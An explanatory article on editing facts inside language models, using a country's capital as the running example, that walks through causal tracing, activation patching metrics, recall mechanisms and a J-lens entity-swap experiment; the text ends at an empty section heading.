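# Editing a Country's Capital Inside a Language Model, and What Else Changes

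## How a model answers a question about a capital, and the two ways to change the answer

Knowledge editing means changing a fact that a trained language model gives, without retraining the model. A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Given "The capital of France is", almost any model continues with "Paris". A researcher can make the model continue with "Beijing" instead by changing the right numbers inside it.

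Editing has a practical use because models learn some wrong facts in training and true facts go out of date. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) starts from this problem. Editing can also help show how a model stores a fact, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses it for this purpose. If changing one small part of the network changes one fact and leaves related facts alone, that is some evidence that the part helped store the fact.

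Capitals make a convenient test case because the answers are short and easy to check, and researchers can compare answers to the same question across nearly two hundred countries. But if an edited model completes "The capital of France is" with "Beijing", that answer is weak evidence of what changed. The model may now process France as if it were China, or it may process France much as before, with one fact different. Researchers have to ask about more than the capital to tell which of these happened.

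### From the prompt to "Paris"

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a neural network that stacks dozens of similar layers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units in which it reads and writes text. A common word usually takes one token, so "The capital of France is" takes five. Rarer names take several tokens each. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes Piet, ro, Men and nea.

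The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and from then on it keeps one running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers added. The tutorial *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* uses Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers in each vector and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. In this model, the five tokens of the France prompt produce 400 residual-stream vectors, one per position after each layer. A researcher can read or overwrite any of them.

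Inside a layer there are two updates, and both are additions. If h is the vector at one position as it enters the layer, the vector that leaves is

h_new = h + a + m

where a comes from attention and m from a feed-forward network, usually abbreviated MLP (for multilayer perceptron).

Attention is the only part of the transformer that moves information between positions. At the position of "is", an attention layer computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, based on how well a vector computed at "is" matches a vector computed at each of those positions. The weights add up to 1. The layer then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the vector at "is". Each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel with different weights. No position can use information from a later one. Information about France computed at the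 position of "France" can therefore affect the next word only if an attention head moves it to "is".

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

m = W₂ σ(W₁(h + a))

A common reading of this formula is that the MLP is a lookup table. The matrix W₁ detects a pattern in the incoming vector, such as "this is France", and W₂ outputs the information the model learned to associate with that pattern. Meng and colleagues base their editing method on a version of this idea.

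After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For the France prompt, "Paris" gets the highest probability. The model predicts only the next token, which may be a fragment of a longer name. Geva and colleagues count "Wash" as the answer where the full answer would be "Washington".

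Geva and colleagues propose three steps by which an answer such as "Paris" gets into the final vector in GPT-2 and GPT-J, models from 2019 and 2021. First, the early MLPs add information about many things related to the subject to the vector at the last token of the subject's name. Attention then brings information about the question to the final position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the fitting attribute from the subject's vector. These models are old and small by now, but the account helps in thinking about edits. In "France's capital is", the vector at "France" cannot depend on the word "capital", which comes later, so it makes sense for that vector to carry information for many possible questions, including ones about the language and the currency. An edit could replace the country that this vector represents, or it could change only the part from which the capital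 is read.

### A fact as subject, relation and object

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (France, capital, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation and installs a new object, marked with a star:

(s, r, o) → (s, r, o*)

Cohen and colleagues give (France, capital, Paris) → (France, capital, London) as one of their examples, and papers as recent as *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) still use the same form. London is a sensible choice because, like Paris, it is a city. A new object of another type, such as a river, would test something else.

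The form doesn't show that some relations allow several answers and others only one. A person can have several siblings, so adding a new one should leave the others in place, and Cohen and colleagues check that it does. A country usually has one capital (Bolivia and South Africa are among the less clear cases), so an edit that makes Beijing the capital of France must also remove Paris.

A researcher has to turn a triple into text before a model can complete it. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) uses a prompt that leaves the object blank, as in "The citizenship of Stephen King is _". Leaving the subject open too makes the prompt a template, with a slot that many entities can fill. In the template "The capital of X is", X can be France, Germany or Japan, and each gives a question with a known answer. One relation can have many templates. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 150 for cities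 alone, some of them formatted like a data file.

Some facts do not fit this pattern. One can force "France gave the Statue of Liberty to the United States" into a triple, but "X gave the Statue of Liberty to the United States" is true only when X is France. This is a one-off fact, meaning that it has no set of matched counterparts. If someone replaces France with China, Beijing is the obvious counterpart to Paris, but the recipient of the Statue of Liberty has no counterpart because China gave no such statue to anyone. It is therefore unclear what a successful edit should produce.

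### Activations and weights

A transformer contains two kinds of numbers, and an edit can change either.

The weights are the numbers set by training, such as the entries of W₁ and W₂, and they are the same for every prompt. The activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights and one prompt, including the 400 vectors in the Llama example. They last for one run, and the next prompt produces new ones.

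To edit activations, a researcher pauses the computation at a chosen layer and position, overwrites part or all of the vector there, and lets the remaining layers run on the altered version. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on another prompt. The weights do not change, so the model goes back to "Paris" as soon as the researcher stops intervening. A weight edit changes the parameters themselves, so the new fact persists for anyone who loads the edited model. Meng and colleagues used both methods in the same paper. They first used causal tracing, which restores single internal states in a run with a corrupted subject, to see which states bring the answer back. They then installed new facts with a rank-one update to one MLP matrix.

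Weight edits and activation edits need different tests for side effects. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an edit to France's capital has also changed the model's answer for Germany. After a weight edit, the researcher can just ask the model about Germany, because every prompt now passes through the altered matrix. With an activation edit, the researcher must apply the same intervention to the Germany prompt and check whether the model still answers Berlin. Without the intervention, the model is unchanged and would answer Berlin anyway. *JLence*, one programmer's reproduction of recent Anthropic experiments on small open models, includes a control of this sort.

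### Swapping the country or changing its capital

An entity swap edits a model's activations so that the model processes one entity as another. If it processes France as China, every answer that depends on the country should change to the one for China. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, tests this by making the same France-to-China edit in prompts about different facts of France (its capital, its language, its continent).

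An attribute edit changes one attribute of an entity and is meant to leave the others unchanged. For example, France's capital becomes Beijing, but France stays in Europe and its people still speak French. Researchers attempt this by changing either the weights, as Meng and colleagues do, or the activations, as Huang and colleagues do. An example from *RAVEL* changes the continent of Paris to Asia, using the value from Tokyo. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". If it answers "Japanese", the edit has also transferred Tokyo's language. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the *RAVEL* data, formally states that an intervention on one attribute should change the output only when the question concerns that attribute.

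For the France example, the two edits should give these answers:

| Question | Unedited model | Entity swap (France processed as China) | Attribute edit (France's capital becomes Beijing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris | Beijing | Beijing |
| Language of France | French | Chinese | French |
| Currency of France | euro | yuan | euro |
| Continent of France | Europe | Asia | Europe |
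| "Beijing is the capital of" | China | China; France if the swap runs in both directions | France, though China remains true |
| Capital of Germany | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

The capital is the only question about France that the model answers the same way after either edit, so an experiment that asks only about the capital can't show which edit was made.

Several cells have more than one correct wording. The answer lists in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) include both Mandarin and Chinese for the language of China, and yuan, RMB, CNY, ¥ and "renmin" (the beginning of "renminbi") for its currency. China is a better partner for France in a swap than Germany would be, because China differs from France on all four questions. France and Germany both use the euro and are on the same continent, so even a perfect swap of those two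 would leave the currency and continent answers unchanged.

The attribute column rests on a judgement about what follows from the new fact. Cohen and colleagues hold that an edit should change facts connected to it by logic or by a chain of relations, and leave alone other facts about the subject that do not depend on the changed object. This is narrower than asking how France would differ if it were governed from Beijing, since that France would probably have many Chinese speakers. A change in another answer that follows, or should follow, from the edited fact is a ripple effect. On this view, "the continent of France's capital" should become Asia, because Beijing is in Asia, while "the continent of France" should stay Europe. Some attributes do depend on the edited fact. Huang and colleagues point out that a city's country determines its continent, so an edit that moves Paris to Japan has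 to move it to Asia as well. A country's capital determines neither its language nor its currency, so those rows should not change.

The row for "Beijing is the capital of" is the least clear-cut. The attribute edit makes Beijing the capital of France, so "France" becomes a correct ending. Similarly, in an example from Cohen and colleagues, if the musician Prince gains a new sibling, that sibling must also have Prince as a sibling. But the edit replaces only (France, capital, Paris) and leaves (China, capital, Beijing) unchanged, so Beijing is now, absurdly, the capital of two countries, and "China" is still correct too. An answer of "France" shows that the edit has reached the reversed question, but a grader who accepts only "France" demands more than the edited triple strictly requires.

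The entity swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* exchanges the France and China components of the activation at every token position, so it can change the answer even when the prompt doesn't mention France. A model completing "Beijing is the capital of" presumably represents China internally before it answers, and the exchange can turn that into France. By the same logic, "The capital of China is" may end in "Paris". Neither answer would count against the swap if the researcher set out to exchange the two countries. If the edit only replaced France with China, the answer to the Beijing prompt should stay "China", because there would be no France to replace.

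The model should still answer that Germany's capital is Berlin whichever edit the researcher makes. An unwanted change in an answer about another entity is a leak, and Germany is a demanding test for leaks because it has so much in common with France. An intervention that acts on "European country" rather than on France could pass every test about France and still change the answer for Germany from Berlin to Beijing.

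## Finding which internal states carry the answer

An activation edit needs a layer and a token position, and the France prompt has 400 such combinations in Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers narrow the choice by patching one state at a time and checking whether the answer changes. These experiments also led to the usual account of how a model recalls a fact, which helps explain why a change at the word "France" can work in a middle layer but have no effect near the end of the network.

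### Causal tracing in three runs

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The method runs the model three times on one prompt, in this case "The capital of France is".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual. The researcher saves every internal state and notes the probability of the right answer, P(Paris).
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vector for "France" before the first layer reads it. If the subject takes several tokens, each of them gets noise. The model has now lost much of the information about which country the prompt names, and the probability of "Paris" falls to a lower value, P\*(Paris).
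3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the noise again but also puts back one saved state, h, at one layer and one position. The later layers compute on a mixture of noisy and clean vectors and arrive at a new probability, P\*ₕ(Paris).

Two differences between these probabilities summarize the result:

TE = P(Paris) − P\*(Paris)

IE(h) = P\*ₕ(Paris) − P\*(Paris)

The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect (IE) is how much of that drop one restored state reverses. For example, if the clean run gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 and the corrupted run gives it 0.10, the total effect is 0.70.

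| State restored (invented numbers) | Probability of "Paris" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| "of", after layer 15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "France", after layer 15 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| "is", after layer 15 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| "is", after the last layer | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Two of these rows would come out the same way in any model. The word "of" comes before "France", so the noise never reaches it and restoring it changes nothing. The model computes its prediction from the vector at "is" after the last layer, so restoring that vector always brings the whole answer back. The experiment is informative about the rows in between. The indirect effects in the table add up to more than 0.70, so they are not shares of a total. The state at "France" can only help by changing later states at "is", so the same influence gets counted twice.

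The noise has to be strong. Meng and colleagues drew it from a normal distribution with about three times the spread of the token vectors, and ran each prompt with ten different noise samples. When they tried noise with the same spread as the token vectors, the total effect was very small, which left too little damage for a restored state to repair.

### What tracing found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise reduced the average probability of the right token from 27.0% to 8.47%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored each state in turn and found strong effects in two places.

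Restoring internal states had the largest effect in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, as expected. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where the effect peaked at layer 15 (counting from 0). Restoring a single residual-stream vector there raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.7 percentage points on average. The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% at the same spot, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points, so the two results agree on the location of the effect but not its size. The best layer also seems to vary between facts. When the researchers chose the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each fact, the average probability rose to 19.5%, which recovers about 60% of the lost probability.

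A residual-stream vector contains everything that earlier layers have added to it, so restoring one does not show which part of the network is responsible for the recovery. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the MLP outputs and the attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where its effect peaked around layer 32.

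They also ran a check that I find more convincing than the averages, because it separates holding information from processing it.

Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at the last subject token but froze the later MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way made no such difference. So restoring an early state at "France" seems to help because the middle MLPs compute something from it, and they have finished doing so by the higher layers. The researchers concluded that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorized about it. However, a good place to restore a state is not necessarily a good place to edit the weights.

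The pattern was similar in GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though the peak was at different layers. Some individual facts did not fit. For "Windows Media Player", the state that restored the correct manufacturer was at "Windows", not "Player", and the Tokyo headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric did not depend on "Electric". A one-token name like France has no earlier token where the important state could be, but South Korea does.

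### Noise or a matched prompt

A researcher can also corrupt the prompt by swapping the country instead of adding noise. The clean prompt is still "The capital of France is", and the corrupted one is "The capital of China is". The researcher copies a state from the France run into the China run and checks whether the model predicts "Paris" again. Zhang and Nanda call this symmetric token replacement (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023). The two country names must have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up.

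The reverse patch puts an internal state from the China run into the France run. If the answer becomes "Beijing", the researcher has simply swapped one entity for the other. Zhang and Nanda tested only the restoring direction and left the comparison of the two directions to future work.

Noise destroys most of the model's information about the subject, including that it is a country. The matched China prompt still identifies the subject as a country and changes only what distinguishes China from France. A state that encodes only "this is a country" is the same in both runs, so patching it has no effect. The matched prompt is therefore more relevant for someone who wants to turn France into China.

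Noise and matched prompts can give different results. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of matched factual prompts and restored five neighboring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token. With noise, they saw a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had. The peak was much weaker with matched prompts, and across window sizes it was two to five times higher with noise. GPT-2 XL answered only 49.0% of these prompts correctly, which adds random variation to the data. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J they found the sharper peak with matched prompts.

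Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never met in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and on normal prompts an average of 0.58 of their attention goes to it. A matched replacement only exchanged the roles of the two names, while noise made the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally steer this copying then repaired the answer under replacement, but only about half of it under noise. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative, and it does not come from factual recall, but it is a reason to distrust a patch that fails in a noisy run.

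### Probability, logit difference and windows

A researcher also has to decide how to measure whether "Paris" came back. Meng and colleagues used its probability. The main alternative is the logit difference, the gap between the scores (logits) that the model gives to two answers before the softmax:

LD = score(Paris) − score(Beijing)

Researchers usually rescale the effect of a patch so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

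effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The two measures can give very different results for the same patch. Suppose the France prompt gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 and "Beijing" 0.002, the China prompt gives the reverse, and a patch into the China run leaves "Paris" at 0.02 and "Beijing" at 0.60. By probability, the patch recovered 1.8 of about 80 percentage points, or about 2%. The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the "Paris" probability to the "Beijing" probability. It rose from −6.0 to −3.4, which is 22% of the way to the France prompt's +6.0. The most likely answer is still "Beijing", so a researcher who checked only that would see no change.

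With matched prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference. How much the last subject token stands out therefore depends in part on the metric.

Another weakness of probability is that it can't fall below zero. If the corrupted run already gives the right answer a probability of 0.03, no component can reduce it by more than 0.03, however strongly it works against that answer. When Zhang and Nanda measured probability on matched prompts in the task with John and Mary, they missed a head known to hurt performance, but they detected it with logit difference. They recommend matched prompts and logit difference where possible. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler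 divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it doesn't need a single right answer.

They also tested patching several layers together. Using the original setup of Meng and colleagues, which corrupts the input with noise and measures the effect on probability, they patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. A window may block corrupted information from entering between the patched layers, or the layers may compute something together that none computes alone. Either way, a peak at "layer 17" from a ten-layer window applies to the whole window rather than to layer 17 alone. This weakens the claim about particular MLPs more than the 8.7-point result, because Meng and colleagues restored only a single vector to get that result.

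### From the country's vector to the answer

Tracing shows where a clean state helps, but not how information gets from "France" to "is". Geva and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with attention knockout, which sets the attention score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, making the attention weight zero. They used about 1,200 questions per model, all of which the model answered correctly. They blocked the final position from attending to the subject in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

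Blocking information from the subject to the final position in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking information from the other words of the prompt reduced it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The final position therefore takes in the rest of the prompt before the subject, and this order held when the subject and the relation swapped places in the sentence.

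To see what the subject's vector contains by then, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to it and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the list in GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". They measured the share of the 50 tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2, it was 4.1% for the average of the subject's token vectors before any layer had acted on them. Removing early MLP updates reduced the share by about 88%, while removing attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. These results are their evidence for enrichment, the first step in their account of recall.

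Geva and colleagues also tested the last step, in which attention heads extract the answer. In 68.2% of the questions, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 wrote an update to the final position whose top token was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When an attention layer did this, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. Extraction fell by up to half when the attention layers were given an early, unenriched version of that vector.

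This suggests that an entity swap should edit the vector at "France" before the upper attention layers read it, because afterwards the vector at "is" already carries "Paris". Facts also seem to be stored partly in attention heads, not only in the MLPs. Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J.

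They note that applying the unembedding to an intermediate layer gives only an approximate reading, especially in early layers. They also note that attention knockout can miss information that moved to another position before the blocked layers, which is why they blocked a range of layers at a time.

### Several contributions to one answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) looked more closely at the extraction step and found several mechanisms that independently push the model toward the answer. They worked mainly on Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 106 handwritten prompts about ten relations. One relation was "has the capital city of", which covered ten countries including Brazil, Spain and Russia.

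The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so researchers can multiply one component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so they can also split its contribution into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

They found attention heads that read mostly from the subject and raise the scores of facts about it, whatever the question. One of these, in layer 17, raised the scores of a country's name, currency and cities. Other heads read mostly from the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers to it. On prompts asking for a capital, these heads favored much the same cities for every country. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the final position also raise the scores of many answers that fit the relation, without favoring the correct one.

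The right answer gets the highest score because it is on both lists. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one head adds 2 to the scores of "Paris", "French" and "euro", and another adds 2 to "Paris", "Beijing" and "London". "Paris" then gets 4 and the others get 2, which makes "Paris" about seven times as likely as any of them. Such runners-up also appear in real output. For "England has the capital city of", Pythia-2.8b ranked "London" first, and "Kuala Lumpur", "Beijing" and "Dublin" were all in the top 50. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, "Belgium" came second and "Paris" third.

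Because recall is additive, swapping France for China needs to change only part of the sum. The heads that respond to "capital" already raise Beijing and other cities, so replacing the facts about France with facts about China should be enough to put Beijing on both lists. An attribute edit looks harder because a head like the one in layer 17 reads the currency and the cities from the same vector.

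Additive recall also shows a drawback of the logit difference. A component that raises the logit of every capital equally adds as much to "Beijing" as to "Paris", so its effect cancels out in the subtraction. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage when the aim is to find what selects the right name. Chughtai and colleagues object that it leaves out how the model comes to produce a name at all, which is also part of answering.

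Chughtai and colleagues classed a head as a subject or relation head if one source contributed more than ten times as much as the other. They describe the boundary around mixed heads as fuzzy, and they did not measure how much each mechanism matters. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Moving the question or moving the country

If the final position receives information about the question before information about the subject, its vector should hold the question but not yet the answer at some layers. Variengien and Winsor (2025) tested this in *Look Before You Leap* on 18 open models, from GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) to Llama 2 70B. Most of their tasks ask for a piece of information in a text, such as the city where a short story takes place. They took the residual-stream vector at the last token of one prompt and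 put it at the last token of another prompt with a different question and story.

In Pythia-2.8b, the result depended on the layer. The first two columns below show the findings on the story task. The last column shows what the same pattern would look like for countries, with a vector taken from "The capital of France is" and put into "The currency of China is".

| Layer of the patch | What the model answers | Country version (illustration) |
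|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | The receiving prompt's own question, about its own story | yuan |
| 15 to 16 | The transplanted question, about the receiving prompt's story | Beijing |
| After 27 | The answer to the prompt that the vector came from | Paris |

In their 2023 preprint, Variengien and Winsor call the middle result request-patching. They tested 106 combinations of model and task, leaving out those in which the unpatched model got fewer than about 70% of the answers right. In 98 of them, the patched model gave the answer to the transplanted question at least 70% of the probability it normally gives a correct answer. The exceptions included a pattern-copying task in the larger models. The patch also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector seems to encode the question's meaning rather than its position in the text. The tasks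 included factual recall, with questions such as "On which continent did Muhammad Ali live?", where the "story" is just what the model knows about Ali.

Variengien and Winsor point out that putting the last-token vector of prompt A into prompt B at some layer gives the same computation as running prompt A and replacing the vectors at all its earlier positions with those from prompt B at that layer. The patch can therefore be described as moving the question from A to B or the subject matter from B to A. Because the second version replaces the vectors at every earlier position, they did not test a patch at the subject alone.

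For the France prompt, though, the two are equivalent. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of China is" share their first three tokens, and since no position can use information from a later one, the vectors there are identical in both runs. Replacing everything before "is" therefore has the same effect as replacing only the vector at "France" with the one at "China". If request-patching holds for capitals, this patch should produce "Beijing" when applied in the middle layers.

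This result depends on the wording. In "France has its capital in the city of", several words follow the country, and Chughtai and colleagues found signs that information about the subject spreads to the words that express the relation. A patch at "France" alone would leave any such information in place.

The division between question and retrieval is also less clear within layers than across them. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found heads that helped retrieve a story's city only if it had a particular name, such as Cusco. They also found that changing only where the attention heads attend in the story, without replacing the vector, gave the transplanted question's answer a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.69 for the full patch, so redirecting attention is evidently not enough to reproduce the patch's effect.

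### A test on a newer model

Llama 2 70B, from 2023, is the newest and largest model in these recall experiments. Its best layers for request-patching fell between 39 and 43 on every task, a much narrower range than in the other models. Variengien and Winsor do not know whether size or architecture explains the difference.

De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, used patching to study nearness, rather than capitals, in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024. Their clean prompts described 249 British towns and cities as "near the city of", and their corrupted prompts gave a distance instead, from five to a thousand miles. Following most of Zhang and Nanda's advice, they patched MLP outputs in windows of five layers. They compared all next-token probabilities because a place can be near several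 cities.

The strongest effect was in the first layers, at the token that completes the number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles". The effect at "miles from" was weaker and more spread out across the layers. De Sabbata and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the tokens in their prompts do not align, because "near" takes one token and each distance takes at least two. A France and China pair avoids that problem. De Sabbata and colleagues' experiment shows that researchers still use the method on newer models, but it can't confirm that those models recall a capital by enrichment and extraction. Anthropic's 2026 France-to-China experiments do concern country facts, but they swap two J-lens vectors, directions tied to the words "France" and "China", at every prompt position instead of searching for a single decisive state.

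## Making the model treat one country as another

A patch from the China run replaces the whole vector at "France", so it also changes anything besides the country that differs between the two runs at that position. To exchange only the part that represents the country, a researcher has to know which directions in the residual stream represent France and China. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compute a direction for every token in the vocabulary, then use two of them to replace France with China. They worked on Anthropic's Claude models from late 2025, mostly Sonnet 4.5, and repeated some experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

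### The J-lens

Geva and colleagues read Sukarno's vector with a method called the logit lens, which assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same directions as the last layer. The J-lens (short for Jacobian lens) instead translates the vector into the last layer's directions before reading it.

Suppose a researcher changes one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ by a tiny amount. The later layers pass the change on, so the final vector at that position shifts a little, and so do the final vectors at later positions. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of a final vector changes as the j-th number at layer ℓ changes. One Jacobian describes one prompt and one pair of positions, so Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from material that resembles training data:

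J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over texts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

This gives one square matrix per layer. To read a vector h, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where W_U is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies just before the unembedding. With the identity matrix in place of J_ℓ, this is the logit lens again. Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ belongs to one token, and that row is the token's J-lens vector. A small push along the row for "France" raises the score of "France", on average, either at the current position or somewhere later in the text.

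Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts matters because the effects of a push toward France depend on the prompt. The push makes "Paris" more likely on a prompt about capitals and "euro" more likely on a prompt about money. The hope is that these prompt-specific effects mostly cancel, leaving a general tendency to say the word "France".

Counting effects on later positions matters too. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model probably looks up basketball at "Jordan", several words before it can use it, so a lens that considers only the next word would probably miss this. The reviewer notes that, in the paper's own comparisons, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token do only slightly better than the logit lens.

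Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. With the J-lens, they find mostly noise up to about layer 38, nameable concepts from there to about layer 92, and little besides the next token after that. They make their swaps in the middle band. J-lens directions also seem to work better for editing the model than those of other lenses. On all three sizes of Claude, the same swap flipped the model's answer substantially more often with J-lens vectors than with logit-lens vectors.

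### Exchanging two coordinates

Call the J-lens vectors for France and China v_F and v_C, and put them side by side as the two columns of a matrix V. The coordinates of an activation h are the amounts of v_F and v_C that, added together, come closest to h. The pseudoinverse V⁺ computes them:

c = V⁺h

The function σ exchanges the two coordinates, and the edit adds the resulting difference to the activation:

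h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

For a small example, suppose that the residual stream had only three numbers, with v_F = (1, 0, 0), v_C = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.3, 0.4, 5). Then h contains 3 units of France and 0.5 units of China, because 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.3, 0.4, 0). The 5 in the third place belongs to neither. After the exchange, the activation should contain 0.5 units of France and 3 of China. The difference σ(c) − c is (−2.5, +2.5), and multiplying it by V gives (−1, 2, 0), so

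h_new = (3.3, 0.4, 5) + (−1, 2, 0) = (2.3, 2.4, 5)

The third number has not changed. In a real model, thousands of dimensions correspond to that third number, and the information they hold about the sentence also stays the same.

The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two vectors overlap. The dot product of h with v_C would be 2.3, which makes the China component look large, but most of that comes from the France vector pointing partly in the same direction. The vectors for two countries probably overlap in a real model too, since both are country names.

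A strength factor α multiplies the added difference. With α = 2, the example becomes (3.3, 0.4, 5) + 2 × (−1, 2, 0) = (1.3, 4.4, 5), which contains −2 units of France and 5.5 of China. The edit is no longer an exchange, because the amount of France is now negative and the amount of China is larger than the original amount of France. This matters for the results below because some answers flip only at α = 2.

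### One swap, many questions

The paper's title refers to a theory from neuroscience, in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. If J-lens vectors work this way, the parts of the model that retrieve capitals, languages and continents should all read the country from the same direction. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making the same France-to-China swap in the prompts "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The model gave the answer for China each time.

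They then ran the test on four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four functions, which are templates like the three above, and four arguments to put into them. Four arguments give twelve ordered pairs, since France to China and China to France count separately, so there were 16 × 12 = 192 trials across the 16 functions. A trial succeeded only if the answer for the swapped-in concept became the model's most likely next token. This happened in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength. Because the trials share arguments, they are less informative than 192 independent trials.

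The overall success rate of 40% is a poor guide to how reliably the method works on countries or numbers. At normal strength, the method succeeded in 42 of 48 trials on countries and in none of the 48 on number words. That leaves 34 successes in the 96 trials on months and animals, and the paper describes months as partly successful and animals as rarely so. The country result covers only four countries, however, and the researchers chose both the countries and the four templates.

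In most failed trials, the model still gave the original answer and ranked the swapped-in answer somewhat lower. The edit apparently moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough, which would explain why doubling the edit helped.

The best predictor of success was how strongly the source concept was present before any edit. Gurnee and colleagues measure this as the cosine similarity between the unedited activation and the concept's J-lens vector, averaged over the argument and answer positions. Countries scored highest and number words lowest. This link follows partly from the formula, because the swap gives China only as much strength as France had. In the example above, France's 3 units produced a change of 2.5. If France had been at 0.6 and China at 0.5, the swap would have moved each coordinate by only 0.1, which would have had almost no effect on the model. A weak result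 may therefore mean only that the edit was small.

The paper offers two explanations for the failed trials with number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-lens directions, or it uses such directions but they don't line up with the vectors for the number tokens. An experiment on the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=" gives some support to the first. When the researchers swapped the intermediate result, 21, for 63, the top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Swapping 4 or 17, which are written in the prompt, changed almost nothing. So J-lens vectors for numbers can carry a computed value, but the model seems to read numbers in the prompt by some other route. The comparison is loose because this experiment used digits and the failed trials used number words.

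Unlike those prompts, the ones containing "France" mostly flipped, even though the country is also written in them.

### Countries that the prompt does not name

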